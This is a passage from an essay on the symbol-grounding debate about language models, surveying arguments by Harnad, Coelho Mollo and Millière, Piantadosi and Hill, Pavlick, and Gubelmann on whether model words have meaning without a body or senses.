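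Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on theories in which an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and has been kept for that reason. Companies train models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters tend to prefer true answers, so this training should favour internal states that track the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a model needs neither a body nor images for its words to refer, and that having both would not be enough.

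In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad responds to the abstract of a paper he says he has only skimmed. He objects that vectors are just more symbols, which a computer manipulates without regard to what they mean. For him, the connection that matters is the ability to recognise and handle the things words refer to, which a robot could have but a language model can't. He accepts that it is unclear how many senses or what kind of body this would take.

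Much of this is a disagreement about which connection should be called grounding, and it doesn't affect what a model writes. Training on ratings does affect the writing, because it helps the model keep better track of the facts and so make fewer mistakes. It also gives the model another way to draw on people's experience. A rater who has dropped wet soap in the shower can mark down a silly answer about holding it, even if nobody has ever written about the mistake.

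In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts rather than in what it refers to. People know what "unicorn" means, although there are no unicorns for it to refer to. On this view, researchers can't tell whether a model has such meanings just from knowing that it learned only from text. They have to look at how its internal states relate to one another.

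To answer questions about a slipping glass, a system needs to know how wetness, grip, weight and breakage are related, whether or not its word "glass" refers to anything. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that their account may help explain why language models do so well. Harnad reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio similarly suggested to him that people may understand some words through how they are used rather than what they refer to. Harnad replied that this may be true, but that knowing how a word is used is no substitute for knowing what it refers to, at least in a theory of human thought. His reply leaves open the possibility that knowing how words are used is enough for a machine to talk well.

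Pavlick thinks it is too early to reject language models as models of human understanding for lacking grounding. They might arrange concepts much as a system with senses would. She argued for looking inside the models before deciding what they have learned. Her main concern is understanding, but evidence from inside a model would also help predict its performance. A model that had learned how swimming, breathing and tiredness are connected should cope with a new question about them, whereas one that had only stored sentences about swimming probably would not.

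Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, argues against Bender and Koller, who devised the octopus thought experiment, that the grounding problem does not apply to language models. He traces the problem to the theory that the mind works like a computer, and says that it arises for natural language only if one assumes a questionable theory of meaning. If Gubelmann is right, Harnad has no good reason to say that the models' words are meaningless. But a model whose words have meaning could still fail a Turing test, for example by forgetting that the judge's sister is divorced and asking how her husband is.
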